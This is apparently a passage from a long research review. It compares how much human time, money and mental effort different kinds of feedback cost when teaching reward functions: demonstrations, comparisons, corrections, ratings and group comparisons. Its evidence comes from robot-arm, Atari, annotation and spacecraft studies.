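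Callaghan's later experiments suggest that the type of feedback a learner selects depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. A Lunar Lander learner that generated new trajectories for each query almost always selected demonstrations. When it used a stored set of trajectories instead, with the same teacher, it selected a wider mix of feedback types.

Choosing questions by information gain didn't always help. In one version of the pizza task, a learner that received only demonstrations reached a final score of 0.998, compared with 0.926 for one that chose among all four types of feedback and 0.839 for one that used only comparisons. Each pizza started empty, and the score measured how closely the learner's pizza matched the teacher's ideal, so a single good demonstration nearly revealed the answer.

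Callaghan also had 11 people teach both tasks, with ten queries per session chosen without considering cost. The learners asked for similar types of feedback as in the matching simulations. But in Lunar Lander, one of the two learners got worse as the session went on. It had mostly asked for corrections first and then comparisons, and Callaghan suspects that people's answers to the comparisons were hard to learn from.

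### Demonstrations first

The fixed schedule that INQUIRE beat comes from DemPref, a method for robots that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues developed in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). DemPref uses demonstrations to narrow down the candidate weightings roughly, then comparisons to narrow them more precisely.

In simulation, a learner given one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as a learner given only comparisons, which needed 30 in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander, and 20 with a robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced about 20, 25 and 10 comparisons respectively. If a comparison takes 10 seconds, a demonstration with the arm saves time as long as it takes less than about 100 seconds.

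This applies only to the first demonstration. Starting from three demonstrations worked worse with the arm than starting from one. Good demonstrations are harder to produce with an arm, and several poor ones can make the learner confident about the wrong weights.

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because they gave similar accuracy in simulation. People demonstrated the task by steering the arm from a keyboard, which many found difficult.

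The participants judged that the arm did the task better after the mixed training, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Some arms trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the target because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the arm in one test set-up.

However, people did not rate the mixed system as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). The computer needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several participants complained about the delay. Fifteen comparisons meant about 11 minutes of waiting in a procedure that took roughly half an hour. A faster computer would have saved people time without changing the questions.

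Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, offer a proof that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration that the robot doesn't influence provides the same information whenever it is given, but the robot can choose better comparisons after seeing it. The argument is sound for a single comparison, but for several it assumes that choosing the best next question each time produces the best sequence, which isn't guaranteed. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

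The proof also only covers when to use a demonstration that the person will give anyway, not whether a demonstration is worth its cost.

### Questions that people can answer

One participant in the robot-arm study found the comparison questions hard to understand. They were chosen by a method called volume removal, which looks for questions that will rule out as many candidate weightings as possible whichever answer the person gives. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. The method worked in practice only because its search usually returned a different question.

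Information gain gives identical trajectories the lowest possible score because it accounts for the person's own uncertainty. The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and throwing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). In this study, the easier questions also taught the robot more.

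Even easy questions can frustrate people. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey argue in *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) that people may find the most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. A robot that asks only about what it doesn't know gives little sign of what it has learned, so its teacher may conclude that the earlier answers made no difference.

### Three ways to charge for an answer

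Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned example costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes/no rating, and they expect the right costs to depend on the task. With these costs, INQUIRE selected a wider mix of feedback and usually more yes/no ratings. The yes/no ratings came at the start in the linear dynamical system, in the middle in parameter estimation, and throughout in Lunar Lander.

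INQUIRE divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration costs 20 and a yes/no rating costs 5, but the logarithm of 20 is only 1.86 times the logarithm of 5. INQUIRE will therefore choose a demonstration over a rating if it provides more than 1.86 times as many bits. A comparison costs 10, so a demonstration needs only about 1.3 times as many bits to be chosen over it.

The table shows how much this matters, using INQUIRE's costs and made-up information gains. The last column follows *Asking Easy Questions*, which subtracts the cost from the information gain. Subtracting requires converting cost to bits, here at an assumed rate of 0.07 bits per unit of cost.

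| Query | Bits | Cost | Bits ÷ log(cost) | Bits ÷ cost | Bits − 0.07 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.5 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Correction | 1.2 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.080 | 0.15 |
| Comparison | 0.9 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| Yes/no rating | 0.5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.100 | 0.15 |

The demonstration ranks first under INQUIRE's rule. Dividing by the cost itself reverses the ranking and puts the yes/no rating first. For the cost of one demonstration, the person could give four yes/no ratings, which would provide 2 bits instead of 1.5 if each were as informative as the first. Subtracting the cost instead puts the comparison first.

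Dividing by cost makes sense when the goal is to learn as much as possible from a fixed amount of a person's time. It's hard to find a similar justification for taking the logarithm of cost, and the logarithm's effect depends on the units. If a demonstration takes 20 seconds and another kind of question takes 5, the penalty for the demonstration is 1.86 times as large. In milliseconds, it's only 1.16 times as large. In minutes, both logarithms are negative and the rule stops working.

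An advantage of subtraction is that the robot can stop asking when even the best question is worth less than its cost. In the table, that happens once the exchange rate rises above 0.1 bits per unit. But somebody has to decide how much a bit is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tested this stopping rule with simulated people and a cost based on how hard a comparison was to interpret, so their test didn't involve human time either.

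INQUIRE achieved the best average trade-off between learning and cost in its experiments, but the researchers measured that trade-off using the same costs they had assigned. The result is therefore evidence that the algorithm can take costs into account, but not that it saves people effort.

### Later methods and measured time

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies cost more directly. Its robot learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. Each type of feedback has a cost and a probability that the person will provide it when asked. To score each type, the robot divides this probability by the cost and by a measure of how far its predictions still differ from the feedback, then adds a bonus for types it has rarely used. The cost of each query is also deducted from a fixed budget.

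In four simulated domains, this method did at least as well as always choosing the lowest-cost type of feedback or the type the person was most likely to provide. When the robot used both demonstrations and corrections, starting with demonstrations worked better in a box-pushing task, but starting with corrections worked better in the vase task. The feedback was simulated, and the robot knew the costs and probabilities in advance, so Anand and Saisubramanian plan to check their assumptions with real people.

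Dividing a query's information by its measured response time, instead of by the logarithm of that time as INQUIRE does, can change which query an algorithm should choose. With the response times and maximum bits from the word-labeling study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, INQUIRE's formula would favour ranking four words (2.42) over picking one of them (1.60). Dividing by the time itself favours picking one word (0.46 bits per second, against 0.40 for ranking), which also reached the target accuracy in slightly less total time.

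## Atari games: demonstrations and comparisons counted in hours of human time

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared types of human feedback by the time they take to give, using nine video games. They trained agents to play without access to the score, using recordings of a person playing and choices between short clips. The researchers could then use the score to check how well each combination of feedback had worked.

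### From recordings and clips to hours

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent first learned to imitate these recordings. The agent then played the game while an annotator compared pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long. The annotator could prefer one clip, call them equal, or say that they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A neural network learned from these choices to predict rewards, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues had used the same approach without demonstrations in 2017, including to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

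The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest at a gradually falling rate. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most runs, a program answered the comparisons using the game's true score, but in some runs contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning answered them.

Ibarz and colleagues allowed an hour for every 750 comparisons, or 4.8 seconds each. At that rate, the full schedule takes 9.1 hours and the shortest takes 1.5. The recordings run at 15 steps per second, so the 10,475 steps of Breakout are about 12 minutes of play and the 75,472 steps of Q*bert are 84 minutes. The table gives the demonstration time for each game and the scores after training on the full schedule with the program's answers.

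| Game | Minutes of demonstrations | Tester's average score | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 12 | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 47 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 37 | 71,023 | No gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | 20 | −8 | 19 | 19 |
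| Private Eye | 12 | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 84 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 64 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The agents in the last column had 1,000 extra comparisons that took no human time. The computer generated them by pairing clips of the tester's play with clips of the agent's early play and marking the tester's clips as better.

### What the hours bought

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, nine hours of comparisons alone taught the agent nothing useful. Rewards are rare in both games, so an unskilled agent almost never reaches one. Most pairs of clips then show play that is equally unproductive, and the annotator provides almost no information by rating them equal. Twenty minutes of demonstrations brought the agent to parts of the games where some clips showed better play than others.

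Q*bert is the clearest example of demonstrations replacing comparisons. An agent trained with demonstrations and the shortest comparison schedule, which together took 2.9 hours of human time, outperformed one trained on the full schedule without demonstrations, which took 9.1 hours. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

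The tester wasn't very good at Enduro, a racing game, and agents that started by imitating the tester scored lower than agents that had only comparisons. In most of the remaining games, demonstrations made no significant difference. Small gaps in the table mean little, because each condition had only three runs and the scores varied a lot. Without demonstrations, for instance, the Q*bert agent scored 7,800 with half of the comparisons and 5,800 with all of them.

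In the games where demonstrations helped, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, clearly improved performance, and half worked about as well as the full set. In Montezuma's Revenge, a fifth is four minutes of play. As in the robot-arm simulations, the first demonstration helped far more than the later ones.

Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. That many comparisons take a person an hour and 20 minutes. The main exception was Private Eye, where comparisons badly damaged the agent's play unless the computer also generated comparisons from the demonstrations.

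### Real annotators and the working day

Ibarz and colleagues say comparisons are an inefficient way to get information from people, yielding a few hundred bits per hour. Their annotators made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons. If every comparison is a two-way choice, each answer carries at most 0.53 to 0.71 bits at that error rate, so 750 answers carry at most about 400 to 540 bits. Many answers carry much less because the learner can already predict them.

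The contractors' answers trained agents about as well as the program's answers in most games, better in Beamrider, and worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Montezuma's Revenge was especially sensitive to mistakes, but the contractors had also tried to help by rewarding what looked like good play. They penalised deaths in that game, which the game itself does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

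The nine hours were also split into many short sessions. The contractors labelled a new batch of clips about every six hours, and the agent completed 12 of its 500 rounds of training between batches. At that pace, training lasts more than ten days and needs about 42 labelling sessions, averaging 12 minutes each. An employer has to keep somebody available for all of them, an inconvenience not included in the hourly total.

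Doing all the labelling before training can fail, though it would be easier to organise. The researchers froze the reward-predicting networks from successful runs and trained new agents on their predictions. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that the network overvalued, and their scores were much worse. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

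### One result in several units

An hour of the tester's time probably didn't cost the same as an hour of a contractor's, and counting hours ignores the difference. The next table recalculates the Q*bert result in other units, assuming for illustration that the tester earns four times as much per hour as an annotator. The last row adds one paid hour of practice before recording.

| Unit | Demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons | 6,800 comparisons | First as a share of second |
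|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, counting each recorded episode as one | 1,138 | 6,800 | 17% |
| Hours | 2.9 | 9.1 | 32% |
| Pay, in annotator-hours | 7.1 | 9.1 | 78% |
| Pay including practice | 11.1 | 9.1 | 122% |

The ranking reverses in the last row, although the agents and their scores are the same. Without the practice time, demonstrations save money as long as the tester earns less than 5.4 times as much as an annotator. Counting other omitted costs would favour demonstrations. For example, if annotators discarded one pair in ten, and each discarded pair took as long as a usable one, the 6,800 comparisons would need an extra hour.

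### Fewer labels do not always mean less time

Research on active learning, in which the learner chooses which items a person should label, offers a cleaner test of how the choice of unit matters. The person gives the same type of feedback throughout, so any change in the ranking of methods comes from how researchers measure human effort.

Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, simulated people correcting a computer's guesses about whether each word in a newspaper sentence was a noun, a verb and so on. They compared random selection with several ways of choosing sentences:

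- If annotators earned a fixed amount per sentence, it was best to choose the sentences the model was least sure about. Choosing the longest sentences also worked well.
- If they earned a fixed amount per word, choosing the longest sentences was worse than choosing at random. It was better to pick sentences on which three models disagreed.
- If they earned a fixed amount per correction, random selection was slightly ahead of everything else, because the other methods sought out sentences with many errors.

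The researchers then estimated annotation time with a formula fitted to data from real annotators:

seconds = 3.795 × words + 5.387 × corrections + 12.57

This formula estimates 114 seconds for a 24-word sentence with two errors, and 127 seconds for two 12-word sentences with one error each. Counting sentences would suggest that the long one takes half the effort of the two short ones, but it saves only about a tenth of the time. The best method, which adjusted for sentence length, reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer estimated hours than random selection. But the formula explained only about 18% of the variation in annotators' times, so the true saving could be quite different.

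*A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2010) used recorded times instead. Annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. In Tomanek and Hahn's earlier work, asking people to label only the words the model was unsure about had reduced the number of words labelled by over 80% compared with random selection. When they added annotation time to the selection rule, the method reached its target accuracy in 2,806 seconds, compared with over 6,060 for random selection. This saved about 54% of the time, a smaller reduction than the earlier one in words. A real project would probably save less, because the algorithm knew in advance how long each sentence would take to label.

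They also found that choosing sentences by the model's uncertainty score divided by annotation time worked worse than choosing at random, because a sentence with twice the score wasn't twice as useful. The ratio worked after they rescaled the score. Bits are a better numerator in this respect, though performance doesn't necessarily improve in proportion to them.

An algorithm's advantage over random selection can disappear when people annotate live. Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, asked two nurses to mark medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes. Each nurse spent 120 minutes on randomly selected sentences and, a week later, 120 minutes on sentences selected by an algorithm that had beaten random selection in simulation. The models' final F-measures, which combine the share of marked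 items that were correct with the share of real items the model found, were as follows.

| | Sentences labelled, random | Sentences labelled, algorithm | F-measure, random | F-measure, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 655 | 232 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Nurse 2 | 651 | 240 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

The algorithm reached similar accuracy with almost two-thirds fewer sentences, but one nurse spent only a little less time labelling and the other spent more. The sentences it selected were more than twice as long as the randomly selected ones, and both nurses also took longer per word. The study can't show which method is better on average, because it had only two nurses and both used random selection first, but it does show that labelling far fewer sentences doesn't always save time. *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) had reached a similar conclusion,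 and Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that labelling fewer sentences doesn't guarantee a lower cost.

The unit of measurement can also change which person looks more productive. *How well does active learning actually work?* (Baldridge and Palmer, 2009) compared two linguists labelling the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One was an expert who spoke a related language, and the other had never worked on Uspanteko. For the same number of word parts, the non-expert with random selection and suggestions from the computer seemed to do better than the expert with selection by uncertainty. But the expert took 4.1 seconds per part and the non-expert took 8.0, so the expert was clearly ahead for the same amount of time.

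Suggestions barely helped the expert. They helped the non-expert on random sentences, but the non-expert did worse with them than without them on the sentences that were hardest for the model. The suggestions were least reliable on those sentences, and a non-expert was less able to tell when they were wrong.

### Which unit to use

Counting queries is a reasonable way to compare two methods of choosing questions of the same type, if the questions take about equally long to answer, but it is a poor way to compare different types of question. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-off for people working with robots, in which approving or rejecting an action is quick but the robot needs more of these answers to learn.

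Minutes are a better unit than queries when the same people could give either type of feedback. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a simulated racing car performed substantially better after learning from people's comparisons than from other types of feedback. If a comparison takes longer to give than other feedback, counting queries will exaggerate an advantage like this one.

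Time per label can still be a poor measure of information if the labels overlap. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched two videos of a robot and judged them on several qualities instead of giving one overall preference. Each label took a little over half as long, because annotators gave several answers after watching the videos once. But a robot that is more careful with a plate may also be more accurate, in which case the second label adds less information than the first. Information per minute may therefore have risen by less than the 1.85-fold increase in labels per minute.

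Money is the right unit when different types of feedback need different people, as with the game tester and the contractors. Workload matters most when effort limits how long someone can continue. An hour of guiding a robot arm by hand may cost an employer no more than an hour of answering questions, but *Asking Smarter Questions* found it far more physically demanding.

Anyone deciding whether to adopt a new feedback type needs to count the time spent training people and building the software, as well as the time spent giving feedback. Baldridge and Palmer call the software for active learning a substantial hurdle, because it has to connect the data, the annotator and a model that keeps changing. Training can also take longer than the labelling. Each of the nurses followed a schedule of about 13 hours, including instruction, practice, warm-ups and breaks, to produce four hours of measured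 work. An experiment needs more careful training than most projects do, and a project that needs hundreds of hours of labels can spread the training over all those hours. For a project that needs only four hours, a feedback type that people can give without training may take less time overall, even if each answer is much less informative.

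## A study of 144 people: mental effort and time for four ways of teaching

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had every participant teach in four ways. They measured time and also mental effort, which hours and wages don't show. Demonstrations were among the easiest feedback to give, even though they have by far the most possible answers. The researchers had expected feedback with more possible answers to take more effort.

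### Two tasks and four types of feedback

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and kept the 144 who completed the study once and in full. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half worked on one-word captions for images.

| Feedback type | Landing the spacecraft | Captioning images |
|---|---|---|
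| Demonstration | Fly the craft with four keyboard controls | Type a caption |
| Approval or rejection | Give a video of one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Comparison | Watch videos of two flights and pick the better one | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking the good part | Select the best stretch of one flight with a slider | Select the parts of the image that best support a caption |

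Each person answered five questions of each type, after seeing an example and practising. The researchers used all 24 possible orders of the four types, so practice and tiredness should have affected each type about equally.

While giving feedback, people also did a second task to measure their attention, pressing a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. The researchers timed each answer from when the question appeared to when the person submitted it, and asked how confident the person was in the answer. After each set of five questions, people rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and judged how frustrating, complicated and easy to use that type of feedback was. At the end, they ranked the four types.

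The table gives the statistically significant differences, along with the final rankings.

| Measure | Landing the spacecraft | Captioning images |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Marking took longest; comparisons took longer than demonstrations and approvals | Marking took longest |
| Rated effort | Marking was hardest; comparisons were harder than approvals | Marking was hardest |
| Reaction time to the circle | Slower during demonstrations than during approvals | Fastest during marking |
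| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrations and approvals than for comparisons and marking | Highest for demonstrations, then approvals |
| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, approval, marking | Approval, comparison, demonstration, marking |

In both tasks, people also found marking the most frustrating and the most needlessly complicated.

The differences in time were larger for captioning than for the spacecraft. After allowing for some people being slower than others, the published test statistics imply that the type of feedback accounted for about 70% of the remaining variation in response times for captioning and 29% for the spacecraft. It accounted for much less of the variation in reaction times to the circle, 22% for captioning and 8% for the spacecraft.

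People didn't always prefer the method that took less effort. With the spacecraft, they ranked comparisons above approvals, although comparisons took longer, felt harder and left them less confident. They ranked demonstrations first for the spacecraft but third for captions, which may be partly because flying the spacecraft is a game.

### Why comparisons were not the easiest

With the spacecraft, people took longer to compare than to demonstrate. Researchers often assume that comparisons are easier because the person only has to make one choice. INQUIRE, for example, which Koppol helped to develop, was tested with demonstrations set as twice as burdensome as comparisons.

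Comparisons probably took longer than demonstrations in the flight task because people had to watch two flights before choosing, whereas a demonstration took only one flight. In the caption task, where people could read both captions at a glance, the study found no evidence that comparisons took longer. The time a comparison takes therefore depends heavily on what the person has to look at before choosing.

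The number of possible answers did not predict effort well. For example, a flight of ten decisions with four controls has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible demonstrations. A slider can select only 55 stretches of that flight, and a comparison has two possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts, so someone flying the craft doesn't consider every possible flight, and someone writing a caption doesn't run through every word they know. A large set of possible answers can make a careful person's demonstration very informative, and in this study it didn't make the demonstration hard to give.

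Marking the good part of a flight probably felt hard for a different reason. People can easily see whether a craft has landed or crashed, but it's much harder to tell which few seconds led to that result.

Comparisons become more of a burden when a system needs many of them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave, including how fast it should move and how close it should come. On average, participants took 4 minutes 10 seconds to choose the settings from a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds to describe their reactions to the robot in their own words. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 answers, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Participants also reported a higher workload for comparisons than for describing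 their reactions on every NASA-TLX scale.

Each of these comparisons took about 44 seconds, while Ibarz and colleagues allowed 4.8 seconds for a pair of short Atari clips. Asking about every pair is the least efficient way to use comparisons, and an algorithm that chose its questions would have needed fewer. The questionnaire also had an advantage because the robot had only a few settings and people could understand what each one did, whereas nobody could fill in a similar form for the thousands of small decisions in a spacecraft landing.

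### Why the two measures of effort disagreed

In the captioning task, people reacted fastest to the circle during the type of feedback they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that longer answers gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Selecting parts of an image takes a series of small clicks, and a person can glance at the circle between them. Reaction time measures how much attention the feedback takes at the moment the circle changes, while an effort rating covers the whole experience, probably including how long it lasted and how annoying it was.

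With the spacecraft, people reacted more slowly during demonstrations than during approvals, but they didn't rate demonstrations as significantly harder. Flying the craft and responding to the circle both required pressing keys, so the slower reactions may have come more from busy hands than from mental effort. The choice of second task can affect the result in this way, and researchers have no standard one (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021, *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*).

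Koppol and colleagues conclude that marking is the most mentally demanding type of feedback, but they base this conclusion on the ratings. The reaction times for captioning suggest the opposite. For someone hiring people to give feedback all day, response times and rated effort are probably the better guide, because they affect how many answers people can give and how long they are willing to continue. Reaction time matters more when people give feedback while doing something else, such as working beside a robot.

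### Simple controls and ready-made clips

The researchers chose simple versions of each type of feedback because they assumed differences would show up even with those. This probably made demonstrations look easier than they often are, because the spacecraft had only four controls and nobody had to move a heavy robot arm by hand.

The clips may have made comparisons easier too. The researchers created the flights themselves, with equal numbers of successes and failures. A system that has been learning for a while produces many attempts of similar quality, which are harder to compare than a landing and a crash.

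The study also provides little evidence about corrections. Koppol and colleagues put corrections and marking in the same category because both let a person respond to part of an attempt. But correcting an attempt requires the person to produce something better, which marking the good part doesn't. For someone who can fly the craft, taking over shortly before a crash might be easier than finding the best stretch with a slider. In the captioning task, marking was closer to giving a rationale, because people were selecting the evidence for a label.

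The largest gap is that no system learned from the answers, so the study can't show which type provides the most information per minute. A comparison that takes longer than an approval has to be more informative to be worth the extra time. People were less confident in their comparisons of flights than in their approvals, but this doesn't show that the comparisons were less accurate, because Koppol and colleagues didn't report how often the answers were right. Five questions of each type are also too few to show how tired people would be after several hours.

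### Changing the interface changes the cost

Some of the effort of giving feedback comes from the judgment itself, and some comes from how the software presents the task. Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for software in general in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*. A confusing menu or information scattered across the screen adds effort that a better design could remove.

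In *Asking Smarter Questions*, 12 people compared movements of a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. In some conditions, the robot first used one extra sentence to tell them which feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, and ask them to focus on it. With this prompt, people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload (p = 0.002 for both), and the robot learned a better reward function from the same number of answers.

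However, if the extra sentence leads people to consider only the laptop, their answers don't show how much the laptop matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations where the robot was unsure about one feature, it learned quickly from these focused questions, but its performance later declined. Some participants wanted to balance several features themselves, and participants overall had no significant preference for the focused questions.

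Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made a bigger change to the interface. Their software arranges all the clips from a round of training in a circular chart, with clips of similar behaviour close together. A person can select a whole branch of the chart, compare it with another branch, move individual clips between the two groups, and then say which group is better. The software also suggests groups to compare and shows which comparisons the person has made.

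One answer about two groups produces several comparisons for training. If one group has five clips and the other has eight, the software creates eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs would produce more data, but when the researchers tried this, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The researchers tested the software with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. The participants trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, once with ordinary comparisons and once with groups. Each method had seven three-minute rounds of feedback, 21 minutes in total. The design deliberately kept the time equal, although the number of answers differed.

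| | Ordinary comparisons | Group comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons produced in 21 minutes | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Share that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better robot | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With only ten people, the difference in reward wasn't statistically significant. Participants considered the group interface more efficient and useful, but harder to use. The person who trained the best robot said comparing groups was also more mentally demanding. The group interface therefore saved time partly by requiring more concentration.

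The new interface's comparisons aren't independent, because eight of them may come from a single judgment about two groups, and if that judgment is wrong, many of the eight are likely to be wrong too. If they were independent, the new interface would have let people provide up to 2.1 times as much information in 21 minutes. It yielded 86.7% more comparisons, and each two-way choice could carry at most 0.51 bits at its error rate of 10.8%, compared with 0.45 bits at the old interface's 12.8%.

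Simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that this overlap matters. When an algorithm chose the groups and each method was limited to the same number of comparisons, group comparisons trained significantly worse agents than ordinary ones (p = 0.035). When a simulated person explored the chart and chose the groups, the agents were slightly better than those trained on ordinary comparisons, but not significantly (p = 0.078). The simulated person used the groups' true average rewards, which real people can only estimate. Choosing what to compare may therefore be as valuable as producing more comparisons, but the simulation probably exaggerates how well people would choose.

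The interface also takes time to learn. Participants trained on the two tools for 30 minutes before they started, longer than the 21 minutes they spent giving feedback with either one. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round, so the chart isn't suited to the enormous variety of answers a language model can produce.

### Letting people choose when to answer

An interface also determines who starts the exchange. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers 20 studies of people training robots. Researchers commonly counted how many answers people gave, but only five studies measured mental workload and only one examined the timing of feedback.

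The same work includes an experiment on the timing of feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted objects in a workshop while a robot delivered and removed crates. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, this question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question themselves whenever they wanted.

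| | The system asked | The person chose when to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

The researchers found no credible difference in workload or in time per answer. Answering prompts may still have taken effort, since sorting the crates probably accounted for most of the workload in both groups and the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

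The prompts produced 76% more answers, but the answers people volunteered were more closely related to how safe they felt. When people chose the moment, those who later reported feeling less safe had given fewer positive ratings. When the system chose, ratings and reported safety were almost unrelated. People may have noticed the robot coming too close but been asked only after that moment had passed.

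Although there were more prompted answers than volunteered ones, they may not have contained more information. If a learner already expects 93% of prompted answers to be positive, each one provides at most 0.37 bits, because it is predictable. For volunteered answers, at 78%, the limit is 0.76 bits. On these averages, nine prompted answers could provide about 3.4 bits and five volunteered answers about 4.0. This calculation leaves out the evidence from when a person decides to give feedback.

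The prompts may have exaggerated the difference because they appeared just after the robot had successfully delivered a crate, which could have encouraged positive answers. The wording may also have encouraged positive answers in both groups. The robot always stopped before a collision, so people could reasonably say that the distance was sufficient even if it had made them uncomfortable. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback. If those people were in the group that had to start the exchange, as seems likely, the average of 5.24 answers is too high for that group.

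The robots in the experiment followed a fixed navigation program and didn't learn from the ratings, so it's unclear which group would have trained a better robot. A robot that relies on volunteered feedback has to interpret silence, which could mean the person was satisfied or too busy sorting crates to respond.

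## Teaching robot arms: what demonstrations cost and when people cannot give them

Demonstrating a task on a real robot arm can be much harder than flying a simulated spacecraft with four keys, which was one of the easiest ways to teach a computer. The arm has six or seven joints, and the person needs some way to move them all. The choice of controls alone can triple the time a demonstration takes.

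### By hand, by joystick or by gesture

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, asked eight people to teach an arm three tasks on a board of electronic parts. The tasks were to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable at least twice around a fixture. Each person taught every task in three ways: by guiding the arm by hand while its motors cancelled its weight, by steering it with a gamepad, and by gesture, moving one hand in front of a sensor while the arm copied the movement. With gestures, the arm followed only while the person's hand was closed, so they could open it and return to a comfortable position without moving the arm.

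Each task had two or three arrangements, for a total of 168 demonstrations. The robot then replayed each recorded movement at least three times, except for unsafe movements, which counted as failures.

| Task | Method | Seconds per demonstration | Successful replays | Seconds of teaching per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | By hand | 17.4 | 88.0% | 20 |
| Peg | Joystick | 26.1 | 99.2% | 26 |
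| Peg | Gestures | 38.2 | 92.7% | 41 |
| Probe | By hand | 19.5 | 83.0% | 23 |
| Probe | Joystick | 39.2 | 80.3% | 49 |
| Probe | Gestures | 41.6 | 72.2% | 58 |
| Cable | By hand | 24.0 | 58.1% | 41 |
| Cable | Joystick | 65.3 | 53.1% | 123 |
| Cable | Gestures | 74.8 | 48.8% | 153 |

The last column is the length of a demonstration divided by the share of replays that succeeded. It estimates how long a person must teach to get one demonstration that works, if a failed demonstration takes as long as a good one. The study's text gives slightly shorter times for the cable task than its table does, and using those times would lower the last two figures to about 116 and 151 seconds.

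The joystick was the most reliable method for the peg, where the arm mostly had to move straight down, but guiding the arm by hand still took less time per success. For the cable, the joystick took three times as long per success as guiding by hand, almost entirely because its demonstrations were longer, since the success rates were similar.

The times are also better evidence than the success rates. Each success rate for the cable comes from only 16 demonstrations, so one success or failure changes it by about six percentage points. The nine-point gap between guiding by hand and gesturing could be due to just one or two demonstrations.

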